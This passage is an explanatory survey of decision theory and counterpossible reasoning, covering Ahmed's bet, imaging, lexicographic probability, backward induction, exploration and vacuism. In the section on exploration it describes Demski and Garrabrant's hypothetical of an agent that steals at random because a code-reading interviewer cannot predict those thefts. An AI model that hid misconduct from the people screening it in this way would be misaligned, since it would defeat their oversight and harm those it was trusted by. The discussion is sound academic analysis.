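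The method also explains why an agent can sometimes keep facts about the future. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* adapts an example from Dorothy Edgington in which someone declines to buy lottery ticket 17, and 17 then wins a random draw. It seems true that he would have won if he had bought the ticket, which assumes that 17 would still have come up. But suppose the lottery company has two identical machines and used the first. It doesn't seem true that 17 would still have come up if the company had used the second. The difference is that the choice of machine helped cause the result, whereas buying a ticket has no effect on the draw. The date of the draw can't explain the difference, because the draw comes after the supposed event in both cases.

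This method requires the agent to already have the right model. If traffic is lighter before eight o'clock, the delay depends on when the woman leaves, so she should not carry it over unchanged. The three steps would still give her 75 per cent if her equations left this out. She also has to choose which variable to set. Some decision theorists propose setting the output of an agent's algorithm instead of the movement of its arm, which changes which beliefs the agent may keep.

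### When the past has already settled the choice

An agent using Pearl's method deletes an equation, and so imagines a break in the normal course of events, much like Lewis's small miracle. This is harmless when the woman thinks about her train, but it can mislead an agent that is certain such breaks never occur and stands to win or lose money on that.

Kment discusses a bet, devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, that illustrates this. The agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or keep it down, and either choice counts as a bet on the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, makes it impossible for the agent to raise its arm.

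| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

The agent cannot influence the laws or what happened yesterday. If it follows causal decision theory and uses Lewis's closest worlds, it reasons that the claim is already true or false, whatever it does now. Raising the arm is $9 better in either case. If the agent gives the claim probability *p*, the expected value of raising the arm is 11*p* − 1 dollars, and that of keeping it down is 11*p* − 10 dollars.

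But if the agent raises its arm, the past and the laws allowed it to, so the claim is false and the agent loses a dollar. If it keeps its arm down, the claim is true and it wins a dollar. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that it should keep its arm down. In the argument for raising it, the agent gets the $10 in a world where the laws make it impossible for the agent to raise its arm, but a small miracle lets it do so anyway.

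One might instead keep the laws intact and let the past differ a little. Some philosophers prefer this account of the closest worlds. It gives the right answer to Ahmed's bet, but Kment shows that it gives the wrong answer to a slightly reworded version.

Kment's own rule, Fixity, is to hold fixed the facts that the decision does not causally affect. An agent that is certain of such a fact must remain certain of it whichever option it supposes it takes. These facts include the laws, the past (unless causes can work backwards), and future events such as the lottery draw. Kment considers it a kind of wishful thinking to think about worlds where they are different. In Ahmed's bet, the agent is certain that raising its arm would be lawful only if the claim were false. It keeps this certainty when it considers raising its arm, so it expects to lose a dollar.

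In a deterministic world, however, only one option is compatible with all the facts that the decision does not affect. If the agent held all those facts fixed and supposed that it took another option, its assumptions would contradict each other. Since the agent is uncertain what those facts are, Kment proposes that it assess each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with them.

In his example, an agent has to assert or deny that a certain principle L is a law of nature, and gains one point if what it says is true. The agent is in a room with three blackboards, and knows that exactly one of them has a true message on it.

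| Blackboard | Probability that its message is true | Is L a law? | What the past and the laws settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | The agent will deny L. |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | The agent will assert L. |
| 3 | 30% | No | Neither; it may assert or deny L. |

To assess asserting L, the agent leaves out the first blackboard, because it cannot assert L given that message. The second and third remain, with probabilities in the ratio 1 to 3, so asserting L has a one in four chance of being right. To assess denying L, it leaves out the second blackboard. The first and third remain, in the ratio 2 to 1, so denying L has a one in three chance of being right. The agent should therefore deny L, although it is 70 per cent confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. Most of the agent's confidence comes from a possibility in which it could not have asserted L, so that possibility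 gives it no reason to assert L.

The rule agrees with evidential decision theory when the agent is certain that facts outside its influence determine what it does, and with causal decision theory when the agent is certain that they don't. When the agent is uncertain, the rule takes a weighted average of the two theories.

This does not yet help the program with the two bills. Ahmed's bettor knows that something has settled its choice but not what the choice is, whereas the program already knows that it will take the five. The program therefore gives no probability to "taking the ten is compatible with the facts", and Kment's rule assigns that option no value at all.

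### Choosing a rule by its results

A programmer building an agent has to choose among these rules. She might reason that an agent that carried the wrong beliefs into its imagined worlds would make worse decisions, but this reasoning is itself counterfactual, because she will build only one agent.

She also has to decide which worlds to include in the comparison. A world where posting a letter makes the sun explode seems irrelevant, and she leaves it out because an agent that took it seriously would do badly. But she can judge that only by using a set of worlds she already considers possible. An agent that assumes the same set will tend to do best in the comparison, so the test is biased towards the standard she started with.

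One response is to accept the circularity. If every justification either stops somewhere or returns to where it began, a standard that supports itself may be the best available, especially if new evidence can still correct it. Perhaps thinking about what might have been is so basic to human reasoning that nobody can check it without using it. But many bad standards also support themselves, so self-support does not give the programmer a reason to choose one standard over another.

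A more useful reply is that a model which predicts what will happen when someone strikes a match can do the same calculation for a match that nobody struck. The model needs no separate concept of what might have been, and people can test it by striking matches. The programmer can therefore reject a rule that relies on mechanisms her experiments contradict. However, observations alone often fit several causal models. To apply her results to the unstruck match, she also has to assume that it was like the ones she tested.

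A program can also follow Pearl's three steps without any argument that they are the right ones, just as people compared their options long before anyone wrote about possible worlds. The circle affects only the programmer's attempt to show that her choice was correct.

It does affect that attempt where the rules disagree about cases that experiments cannot settle. Suppose we have a record of a thousand agents that took Ahmed's bet in a deterministic world. Every agent that raised its arm lost $1, and every agent that kept it down won $1. Someone who accepts Kment's rule will take this as evidence for keeping the arm down. Someone who accepts Lewis's closest worlds will reply that each winner would have won $10 by raising its arm, and each loser would have lost $10 by keeping it down.

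## How can probabilities be assigned given something known to be false?

Once an agent has chosen which beliefs to carry into an imagined world, it may still find that several different things could happen there, and to compare its options it needs to know how likely each of them is. The usual formula for the probability of B given A divides the probability that both are true by the probability of A:

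P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that A is false, both numbers on the right are zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this happens to any agent that knows its own behaviour. The program that knows it will take the five-dollar bill gives probability zero to taking the ten, and also to taking the ten and getting ten dollars, so the formula gives 0/0. This has no definite value, because any number multiplied by zero gives zero. The program could believe that taking the ten would certainly bring it ten dollars, or certainly bring it nothing, and either belief would be consistent with the formula.

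### Imaging

Suppose the match owner finds a match with an unburnt head and wonders whether her flatmate has already tried to strike it. Only a dry match lights, so if he did try, the match must have been wet. That leaves three possibilities:

| What may be the case | Probability | Closest world where he struck it |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, and he did not strike it | 0.7 | It is dry and lights. |
| Wet, and he did not strike it | 0.2 | It is wet and does not light. |
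| Wet, and he struck it | 0.1 | The same world |

If she uses the formula to condition on "he struck it", she discards the first two rows. The third row has no flame, so the probability of a flame is 0/0.1 = 0.

Imaging, a rule that David Lewis introduced in 1976, keeps all three rows and moves the probability of each to the closest world where he struck the match. The 0.7 goes to a world where the match is dry and lights, and the other 0.3 ends up in worlds where it is wet. The probability of a flame is therefore 0.7.

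Conditioning gives the right answer if she learns that he struck this match, and imaging gives the right one if she wants to know what would have happened if he had struck it. Soares and Fallenstein's program takes the better option only when cosmic rays hit it. It evaluates that option incorrectly because it conditions on taking it, and so assumes that cosmic rays have hit.

Now the flatmate says he never touched the match, and she believes him. She crosses out the third row and divides the other two by 0.9, which gives 7/9 for a dry match and 2/9 for a wet one. Conditioning on "he struck it" now gives 0/0. Imaging still gives a flame a probability of 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

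Imaging needs a closest world for every world the agent thinks possible, so the dispute about similarity applies to it too. If the owner thought that the world closest to one with a dry, unlit match was one where the match is wet and stays unlit, imaging would give a flame a probability of zero, and she couldn't use the rule to detect her mistake. When several worlds tie for closest, a more general version of the rule divides the probability among them in shares she has to choose. For the codebreaker, who supposes that P equals NP, there is no possible world to move the probability to. She could try impossible worlds, but it is unclear whether the results would obey the laws of probability.

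### Conditional probabilities without division

Another repair is to stop defining conditional probability by a division. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces this idea to Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. A Popper function takes two claims and directly gives the probability of one given the other. It has to obey three rules:

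- The probability of A given A is 1.
- If B and C exclude each other, the probability of "B or C" given A is the sum of their probabilities given A.
- The probability of "B and C" given A is the probability of B given A, multiplied by the probability of C given "A and B".

The last rule takes the place of the old formula. When B has a positive probability, one can divide by it and get the usual answer. When B has probability zero, both sides of the rule are zero whatever the conditional probability is, so the owner may give a flame a probability of 7/9 on the supposition of a strike that she is certain never happened.

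The rules still limit the probabilities she can assign on such suppositions. If, given a strike, she assigns 0.1 to her flatmate having used his left hand and 0.05 to his having used it and the match having lit, she must assign 0.5 to a flame given a left-handed strike. But the rules don't determine whether the probability of a flame given a strike should be 7/9 or 0. If she found out that her flatmate had lied, 0 would be right, because a struck match with an unburnt head was wet, whereas 7/9 is the right probability that the match would have lit if he had struck it. A Popper function has only one value for "a flame, given a strike", so she has to decide beforehand which of these probabilities it represents.

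Such numbers might come from lexicographic probabilities. The agent has a ranked list of probability distributions, which Halpern suggests thinking of as hypotheses about how the world works. It uses the first until it observes something that had probability zero under that hypothesis, and then falls back on the next. The owner's first hypothesis is that her flatmate told the truth. Her second may be that he tried the match and forgot. If she learns that he did strike it, she drops the first and concludes from the second that the match was wet. To work out what would have happened if he had struck the match, she would need a different second distribution, in which the match is still dry with probability 7/9.

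The name comes from the way dictionaries order words. An agent compares two options by its first distribution, and uses the second only to break a tie. In a case like one of Halpern's, the first distribution gives a grey horse and a bay horse equal chances of winning, and the second gives the grey a probability of 1. The agent prefers a bet that pays $1 if the grey wins to one that pays $1 if the bay wins. If the bet on the bay pays $1.01 instead, the agent prefers that one. No loss under a later distribution can therefore outweigh a gain of one cent under the first. If the owner's first distribution rules out a gas leak, she will strike a match in her kitchen for the slightest convenience, even if the second predicts an explosion.

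An agent can also give the strike an infinitesimal probability ε, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A strike with a flame then has probability 7/9 × ε, so the old formula gives (7/9 × ε)/ε = 7/9. Halpern proves that infinitesimals and lexicographic lists can represent exactly the same comparisons between options when there are finitely many worlds, though infinitesimals can represent more when there are infinitely many.

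None of these methods gives the codebreaker a probability. An agent using Halpern's Popper functions cannot condition on a claim that is true in no world, and a lexicographic list gives no conditional probability when every distribution on it assigns the claim probability zero.

### Moves that never happen

Game theorists need these methods because a player's best move can depend on what would happen after a move that nobody will make. Pacuit and Roy use a game with three turns in their lecture slides. Call the payoffs dollars:

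1. Ann can stop, which gives her $2 and Bob $1, or pass.
2. Bob can stop, which gives Ann $1 and him $6, or pass.
3. Ann chooses between $7 for herself with $5 for Bob, and $6 for each of them.

Backward induction solves the game from the end. On the last turn, Ann would take $7 and leave Bob $5. Bob would do better to stop on his turn and take $6, which would leave Ann with $1. So Ann stops at once for $2, and Bob never gets a turn.

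Ann stops because of what Bob would do on his turn, but he would be deciding after seeing her make a move to which he had given probability zero. He could conclude that she had doubts about how he reasons, or that she had made a mistake. Either way, it would no longer be common knowledge that both are rational (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains, Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny argued from this that the reasoning undermines itself. If Bob knows everything Ann knows, he can work out that his turn will not come, so if it does come, he has to give up something the argument relied on.

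In Pacuit and Roy's game this doesn't affect what Bob should do, because by passing he could never get more than the $6 he can have for certain. Halpern devised another three-move game in which his conclusion matters a great deal. A game of this kind, in which Ann and Bob always receive the same amount, might have these payoffs:

| Turn | Who moves | If that player stops | If that player passes |
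|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | $2 each | Bob moves |
| 2 | Bob | $1 each | Ann moves |
| 3 | Ann | $0 each | $3 each |

By backward induction everybody passes and both get $3. Robert Aumann had proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome, for a class of games that *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) calls natural. He stated the theorem at a round table in 1998, and Robert Stalnaker then said that common knowledge of rationality does *not* imply that outcome. According to Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, both had correct proofs and were apparently using the same definitions. They agreed that a player is rational if she would choose rationally at every point in the game, were she to reach it.

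Stalnaker's result allows for the following case. Ann is going to stop at once, and both players know it. If she passed instead, Bob would be so surprised that he would no longer know what she would do on the last turn. If he then thought she would pass again with probability *p*, passing would be worth 3*p* dollars to him and stopping would be worth $1, so with *p* below one third he would stop. Ann knows this, so she expects only $1 from passing and stops for $2. She would pass if the last turn came. Both players would choose sensibly at every point, given what they would believe there, and both know this about each other, yet they end up with $2 each instead of $3.

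Aumann judges Bob's choice by what Bob knows in the actual situation, including that Ann would pass on the last turn. Given that knowledge, Bob would be irrational to stop, so Ann can safely pass.

Halpern shows exactly how the two results differ by using a "selection function", which picks the situation that would obtain if the game reached a given turn. The game must reach that turn in the situation it picks. If the game reaches that turn anyway, nothing changes, and from that turn on everybody would make the same moves as before. This last condition preserves the fact that Ann would pass on the last turn, but not Bob's knowledge of it. Aumann's theorem holds again if one adds that Bob, on finding that his turn has come, still rules out the later moves by Ann that he had ruled out before. The two results therefore differ in which of Bob's beliefs carry over into a world where Ann passes.

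One can defend Aumann's answer by assuming that the players treat every turn as the start of a new game. Bob then assumes that Ann will be rational from now on, whatever she did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this assumption as acceptable after a single surprise, but less so if surprises keep happening.

Stalnaker's reading seems closer to what Ann needs to know. She only supposes that she passes, but in that world Bob sees her do it, so he would revise his beliefs as he would after any other surprise. The assumption that he is rational does not determine how he revises them. If his first back-up hypothesis is that her hand slipped, he will still expect her to pass on the last turn, and will pass himself. If it is instead that she plays erratically, he may stop.

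### Decisions in states that never occur

In *Agreeing on decisions*, Tarbush (2013) considers what an agent would do if it knew less, but does not use probabilities. The paper's example is a theorem by Michael Bacharach about people who would act alike if they had the same information. If what each person is doing is common knowledge among them, they must all be doing the same thing, even though their information may differ.

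The proof relies on the Sure-Thing Principle. For example, a woman who would take an umbrella if the forecast said rain, and also if it said sleet, should take one if she knows only that it will be one or the other. Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that in Bacharach's model she has always read the forecast. The principle then requires a decision based on information that she does not have in any state of the model.

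Tarbush supplies the missing states by duplicating every original state for each way in which the woman could know less. In some of the duplicates she cannot tell rain from sleet, while everybody else still thinks that she has read the forecast. Tarbush calls these states "fake" because they never occur, but the woman's decision rule still applies to what she would know in them. The proof shows that like-minded people would have to choose the same action given the information they have in fake states, and that the same holds for their real choices.

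The construction also keeps the supposition separate from belief. No agent in the model, in a real state or a fake one, ever considers a fake state possible, so adding these states doesn't change anyone's real beliefs. It also requires no ranking of worlds by similarity. But it covers only suppositions in which an agent secretly knows less, and Tarbush says it is not obvious how to apply it to backward induction. When Ann passes, Bob learns something he had ruled out, and a duplicate in which he merely knows less can't represent that.

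### Trying every action now and then

An agent could also avoid 0/0 by assigning no probabilities to its own actions before it chooses. In Bonanno's models, a player who has not yet chosen has beliefs about what would follow each available action, but not about which one she will take. This suits someone who is still deciding, but it is harder to impose on a program that can read its own source code and work out what it will do.

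Demski and Garrabrant discuss the opposite approach, in which the agent makes sure that it might take any action. In "epsilon-exploration", it takes each action with some small probability. If the program with the two bills takes the ten in one round out of a hundred, then "it takes the ten" and "it takes the ten and gets ten dollars" both have a probability of 0.01, so their ratio is 1. If the program faces similar choices often enough, it also learns from experience what the ten is worth.

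The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it would know whenever it was not exploring that it would not take the ten, and it would again assign that action probability zero. It might also treat its experiments as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary choices. To prevent this, Demski and Garrabrant suggest a simple rule under which the agent does something else if it is too sure of what it will do. The drawback is that the agent must actually take bad actions sometimes, just as a pedestrian who explored would occasionally step in front of a car.

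Even harmless experiments can mislead an agent when somebody else predicts its behaviour. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent applies for work as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Each job pays $1,000 and gives the agent a chance to steal $500, but the interviewer rejects any applicant that would normally steal. The agent is normally honest but steals in one job out of a hundred, at random. The interviewer cannot foresee these thefts, so the agent gets hired and makes $1,500 each time it steals. In its records, stealing now pays better than honesty. If the agent therefore makes stealing its normal practice, the interviewer will see this in the code and reject it, and it will earn nothing. Occasionally deciding at random to be honest won't help, because the interviewer will already have rejected the agent.

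Exploration fails here because it changes what the agent does without changing what the interviewer expects. If she could tell when the agent was going to explore, she would reject it on exactly those occasions, and the agent would learn that stealing earns nothing. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* gives this as the general reason why exploration fails: some problems contain predictors that cannot tell when the agent explores.

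### Exploring early

The post's remedy uses logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. It adjusts the prices as it computes, so no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. A ticket on "the 10,001st decimal digit of pi is odd" might cost 50 cents at first and close to a dollar once the method has worked out the digit. Statements about a program's output have prices too. The price of "this program takes the ten" may start well above zero and fall towards it as the method works through the program's code.

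In early exploration, an early stage of this process determines whether the agent explores. For example, the agent might steal only if some digit of pi that it can't yet compute is 7. Stealing has a positive probability at that stage, so the agent can condition on it. A predictor that has computed for longer can work out the digit and foresee the theft. The interviewer would then reject the agent whenever it was about to steal, so the records would correctly link stealing with rejection.

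But later in its reasoning, the agent can work out the digit too. It then knows whether it is going to explore, so on an ordinary day it knows that it won't steal, and conditioning on a theft again means dividing by a number close to zero. The agent could keep using its early beliefs about stealing, but then it would have to ignore everything it has learned since.

The post sets up a test environment with the same conflict. The agent forecasts the result of each action, and the environment usually carries out the action with the best forecast but sometimes explores. The agent also receives an observation, which may be useful but can reveal whether this is an exploration round. Suppose the ten-dollar bill is equally likely to be in a red or a blue envelope, with the five in the other, and the observation reveals both this and where the ten is. An agent that ignores the observation can condition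 on either action, but averages only $7.50. If the observation shows that the ten is in the red envelope and that the environment will not explore, an agent that uses it knows it will get the red envelope, and cannot compute what it would have won with the blue one. The environment scores an agent on its winnings and on its forecast for the action carried out, which is the only forecast that can be checked.

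One participant in the discussion below the post called exploration "a hack". Another asked why, then, standard methods for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts rely on it. The answer was that a gambler who will play many rounds can use what she learns from a poor machine later, whereas in a single decision, exploration only makes the counterfactuals well defined. The critic wanted a theory based on the uncertainty an agent naturally has while it is still thinking and might yet find a good argument for any of its options. Such a theory would suit an undecided agent, but the program that has already worked out that it will take the five no longer has this uncertainty.

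## Does everything follow from an impossible assumption?

The codebreaker still wants to know what she could read if P were equal to NP. The theory of closest worlds does not help her. There is no possible world where they are equal, so on this theory every conditional that begins "if P were equal to NP" is vacuously true, as is every other counterpossible.

The usual objection is a pair of sentences adapted from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. To square a circle is to construct, with only a ruler and compass, a square of exactly the same area, and mathematicians have proved that this is impossible. Now consider:

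- If Hobbes had squared the circle in secret, sick children in the Andes would have cared.
- If Hobbes had squared the circle in secret, sick children in the Andes would not have cared.

Most people would call the first sentence false and the second true, because the children had no way of knowing what Hobbes was doing and had more urgent worries. Vacuists hold that both sentences are true, while nonvacuists hold that some counterpossibles are true and others false.

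Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the fullest defence of vacuism. He compares counterpossibles with statements such as "every unicorn is a fish", which logicians count as true because no unicorn is an exception. He adds that a true counterpossible can still be useless or misleading. On his view, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles could not have used it to prove the theorem, because he would first have needed to know that the conditional was true without relying on the theorem. A historian who said that Hobbes would have become Lord Chancellor if he had squared the circle would also be saying something true, but she would mislead her audience into assuming she knew of some political connection.

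Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend nonvacuism against his main arguments.

### What vacuism keeps simple

One argument for vacuism that goes back to David Lewis uses three principles that seem uncontroversial. Suppose it is both raining and not raining.

1. Every supposition implies itself. So if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining and not raining.
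2. By explosion, "it is raining and not raining" logically implies "scarlet is a shade of green".
3. Whatever follows logically from something that would be the case would also be the case.
4. So if it were raining and not raining, scarlet would be a shade of green.

A nonvacuist has to reject one of the first three lines. Williamson thinks the third line describes how people normally develop a supposition. He asks how they could have come to use a conditional that fits this pattern except in the rare cases where the antecedent is impossible.

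Berto and colleagues reject the third line. They add impossible worlds in which a statement can be true although some of its logical consequences are not. They keep the principle for suppositions that could be true by assuming that every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world. The match owner can therefore still use the principle, because she never has to consider an impossible world to work out what would have happened if she had struck the match.

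This reply blocks the argument, but not all nonvacuists accept the assumption about closeness. Kocurek gives a possible counterexample. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Suppose this is necessarily false. Then "if Lewis were right about possible worlds, they would not be as real as ours" has a possible antecedent, since he could have held the opposite opinion. The conditional still sounds false to someone who holds his actual opinion fixed and so considers a world where that opinion is right, which is impossible. The restricted principle is also hard to apply. Before the codebreaker had her proof, she could not tell whether P = NP was possible, so she could not have known whether the principle applied.

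*The Problem of Counterpossibles* (Ferreira, 2018) develops one compromise, a moderate nonvacuism like Kment's. On Kment's version, counterpossibles about what water is made of can be false, but those whose antecedents contradict logic are still all true. This would help a chemist who wonders what would happen if water were hydrogen peroxide, but the codebreaker would still have to choose which axiom to give up.

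### Two names for one planet

Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, seen in the evening and in the morning. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would also have hit Phosphorus. Williamson takes this to show that one can always replace one name for a thing with another in a counterfactual. He compares two kinds of probability, confidence and physical chance. Someone may be more confident that Hesperus will explode tonight than that Phosphorus will, but the physical chance must be the same because there is only one planet. He argues that counterfactuals are normally like physical chances, since they concern the planet and not how people think of it.

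Nonvacuists can't accept without restriction that two names for the same thing may be exchanged. "If Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Hesperus would not be Phosphorus" is trivially true. Replacing the second "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" gives "if Hesperus were not Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not be Phosphorus", which Berto and colleagues consider false. Astronomers would have made a mistake, but it wouldn't follow that a planet was distinct from itself.

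They reply that the exchange is safe only when the supposition could be true, as it could for the rocket. They add that a sentence can be sensitive to such exchanges without being about names or thoughts. Many philosophers accept this for claims that one fact holds in virtue of another.

Williamson objects that counterfactuals would then follow one rule for possible suppositions and another for impossible ones. Kocurek answers with a single rule for both, which allows the names to be swapped whenever the identity would still hold under the supposition. Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus if the rocket had stayed on course, so the names can be swapped there, but not when we suppose that Hesperus was not Phosphorus. With this change, the reply seems to succeed.

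The program that chooses between two bills needs to be able to suppose that its code yields ten without supposing that five is ten. Its code yields five as a matter of mathematical fact, so "five" and "the number this code yields" necessarily refer to the same number. If the program could always substitute one for the other, supposing that its code yields ten would amount to supposing that five is ten. It would then be reasoning about a different arithmetic instead of a different choice.

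### Proof by contradiction

Williamson's best evidence comes from mathematics. Let *p* be a prime number, and let *p*! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *p*. A mathematician explaining why there is no largest prime might say:

1. If *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be prime. (Dividing it by any number from 2 to *p* leaves a remainder of 1, so none of the primes up to *p* divides it, and there would be no others.)
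2. If *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would not be prime. (It is larger than *p*.)
3. So if *p* were the largest prime, *p*! + 1 would be both prime and not prime.
4. Nothing is both prime and not prime, so *p* is not the largest prime.

The first three lines are counterpossibles, and the proof is sound, so they ought to be true. Williamson argues that nonvacuists have trouble with every proof that starts from a hidden impossibility and derives an obvious one. Nonvacuists want to consider worlds where the hidden impossibility holds and the obvious one does not, but if those are the closest worlds, the counterfactual the proof needs is false.

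Berto and colleagues point out that everyone can use the last step. If B would be the case if A were, and B is not the case, then A is not the case. This holds in their system with or without impossible worlds. Kocurek reports that they appeal to context for the earlier steps. In a proof, mathematicians hold the rest of mathematics fixed, so they consider only worlds where ordinary mathematical reasoning still works.

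Williamson anticipated this and objected that if context could determine whether arithmetic stays fixed, line 3 should lead people to stop holding it fixed, because the line shows that the supposition is hopeless otherwise. But line 3 continues to sound true. The objection is fair, and nonvacuists still need independent evidence that context works as they say.

The codebreaker may provide some. While she was looking for her proof, she wanted to know which absurdities P = NP would lead to. Now she wants to know which messages an attacker could read, and the absurdities don't interest her. A vacuist could answer that only the codebreaker's interests have changed and that all the conditionals were true throughout. But the vacuist then has to explain why mathematicians state only some of these conditionals as steps in a proof. Williamson answers that a mathematician may use a conditional only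 once she has proved it or can clearly see that it follows. Kocurek thinks that vacuists still have to spell out such conditions in detail, and that neither side has a complete account.

### Why the sentence about Hobbes might only seem false

If vacuism is right, most people are wrong about the sick children. People judge a counterfactual by supposing the antecedent and asking whether the consequent would then be true. Williamson attributes their error to a rule of thumb by which, once they have accepted one conclusion, they reject any other that is inconsistent with it. In the Hobbes case, they imagine a man doing geometry in his room and conclude that the children would not care. They then reject the sentence in which the children do care, without considering whether the circle can be squared.

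When the supposition is possible and the counterfactual people accepted is true, the rule never leads them to reject a true counterfactual. Williamson thinks it misleads them when the supposition is impossible, and gives a mathematical example: "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3." This sounds false, because multiples of 3 are never next to each other. But there is also an argument that it is true. 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would also be a multiple of 3. Adding 1 to 289 would then give another multiple of 3, 290.

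Both arguments use ordinary arithmetic, and the first is merely easier to find. Williamson describes a race between the two conclusions, in which people accept whichever they reach first and reject the other. He thinks nonvacuists mistake this difference in speed for a difference in how close two impossible worlds are to the actual one.

Berto and colleagues reply, according to Kocurek, that the rule makes a wrong prediction. It predicts that "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" should sound incompatible, but people can happily accept both. Williamson uses a similar pair himself to show that the rule has exceptions, and he says that people can override it when they think carefully, so the reply does not refute him. But his explanation is vague about when people will override the rule, and as Kocurek observes,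 it is difficult to say what would count as evidence against the explanation.

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, finds a further difficulty. Williamson also holds that a claim is necessary if it would be true whatever else were the case. To judge it necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus, people would therefore have to accept that claim even while supposing that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. But under that supposition they accept that Hesperus is not Phosphorus, so by the rule of thumb they reject the claim that it is, and would judge that the claim is not necessary. The same argument works for every necessary truth, so people would think that nothing is necessary, and they don't think that.

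Torza suggests that people follow a weaker rule, under which they reject inconsistent pairs only when the supposition is itself consistent. For instance, somebody who supposes that a figure is a round square will accept both that it is round and that it is square. The weaker rule also fits the sentences about rain and is compatible with vacuism.

However, the weaker rule makes the Hobbes sentences harder to explain. The supposition is impossible, so the rule gives people no reason to reject the sentence in which the children care. A vacuist might say that people apply the rule because they have not noticed the impossibility. That would not explain the philosophers Kocurek mentions, who know that the antecedent is impossible and accept "every unicorn is a fish", but still judge some counterpossibles false.

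### If an undecidable problem were decidable

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, tries to settle the matter without relying on such intuitions, by using an established branch of mathematics. In computability theory, a "problem" is a collection of yes-or-no questions. It is decidable if there is one algorithm that answers all of them correctly, each in a finite number of steps. Three undecidable problems matter here:

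| Problem | What each question asks |
|---|---|
| Validity | Is this sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not") true purely because of its form? |
| Halting | Will this program ever stop if it runs on this input? |
| Arithmetical truth | Is this sentence about the whole numbers true? |

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides validity. Mathematicians nevertheless accept the first of these conditionals and reject the second:

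- If validity were decidable, halting would be decidable too.
- If validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

Computability theorists compare undecidable problems using Turing's idea of an oracle machine, an ordinary program that can also look up the correct answer to any question from one particular problem. If a program that can look up the answers to problem A can decide problem B, then B is "reducible" to A.

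The halting problem can be reduced to validity in first-order logic. For any program and input, one can write a first-order sentence stating that the program eventually stops on that input. Properly constructed, the sentence is valid exactly when the program stops. A machine that can look up validity can therefore decide halting by writing the sentence and looking it up. The reduction also works in reverse, because a program that searches for a proof of a sentence stops exactly when the sentence is valid.

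The machine can also settle some questions about numbers by looking up such answers. To find out whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, it can write a program that checks the even numbers one by one and stops at the first exception, then look up whether that program ever stops.

This method does not work for every question. Suppose the question is whether, for every number, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by two. An exception would be a number with no such pair beyond it, which no finite search can confirm. The machine could use its oracle to check each number in turn, but the oracle can't determine whether these checks ever reach an exception, because it covers only programs that don't use an oracle.

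A stronger oracle would answer it, but sentences of arithmetic can switch between "for every" and "there is" any number of times, and each further switch generally requires a stronger oracle. Arithmetical truth includes all of these sentences, so it is not reducible to validity.

Jenny argues that both conditionals are counterpossibles. Algorithms are abstract objects, like numbers, so if there is no algorithm for validity, there could not have been one. A god might know which sentences are valid, but not by following an algorithm. Textbooks use such conditionals to explain reducibility. In his textbook, Martin Davis puts it as a question: "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If that is what reducibility means and vacuism is true, every undecidable problem is reducible to every other, and the theory has nothing of its own to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should give up vacuism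 rather than tell mathematicians this.

The case also avoids a common complaint about nonvacuism, that nobody knows how to rank impossible worlds. Jenny takes the ranking from the mathematics. Roughly, each world is the collection of problems decidable there, including everything reducible to any of them. The actual world is the smallest collection. In the closest worlds where validity is decidable, the halting problem is also decidable, but arithmetical truth is not.

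### The same claim about a possible case

A vacuist can reply that the textbooks use the counterfactual as shorthand for something possible. On this view, mathematicians mean that there is an algorithm that would decide halting if it had complete information about which sentences are valid. It is possible for somebody to have that information, even though no algorithm can decide validity.

Another suggestion, that the conditionals concern machines that work infinitely fast, replaces the impossible case with the wrong possible one. Such a machine might take a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could settle the validity problem by listing every valid sentence. But Jenny points out that it could also settle pairs of undecidable problems where neither is reducible to the other. On this reading, each would wrongly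 count as reducible to the other.

Jenny concedes that the version about information picks out the right relation, and objects only that people don't come to understand reducibility that way. Hartley Rogers's textbook, which trained a generation of mathematicians, introduces the idea with a counterfactual. It then shows that a simpler formal definition leaves out a case that should count, and only afterwards defines reducibility using oracle machines. Readers who see that the simpler definition is too narrow must already partly understand reducibility.

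This shows that the counterfactual helps people find the right definition. But mathematicians can state and prove their results about oracle machines without supposing anything impossible, so the vacuist's view does not threaten their subject. The vacuist still has to explain how Rogers's readers could have used the conditional to learn to tell reducible problems from irreducible ones, if it is true of every pair of undecidable problems.

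### Choosing between impossible options

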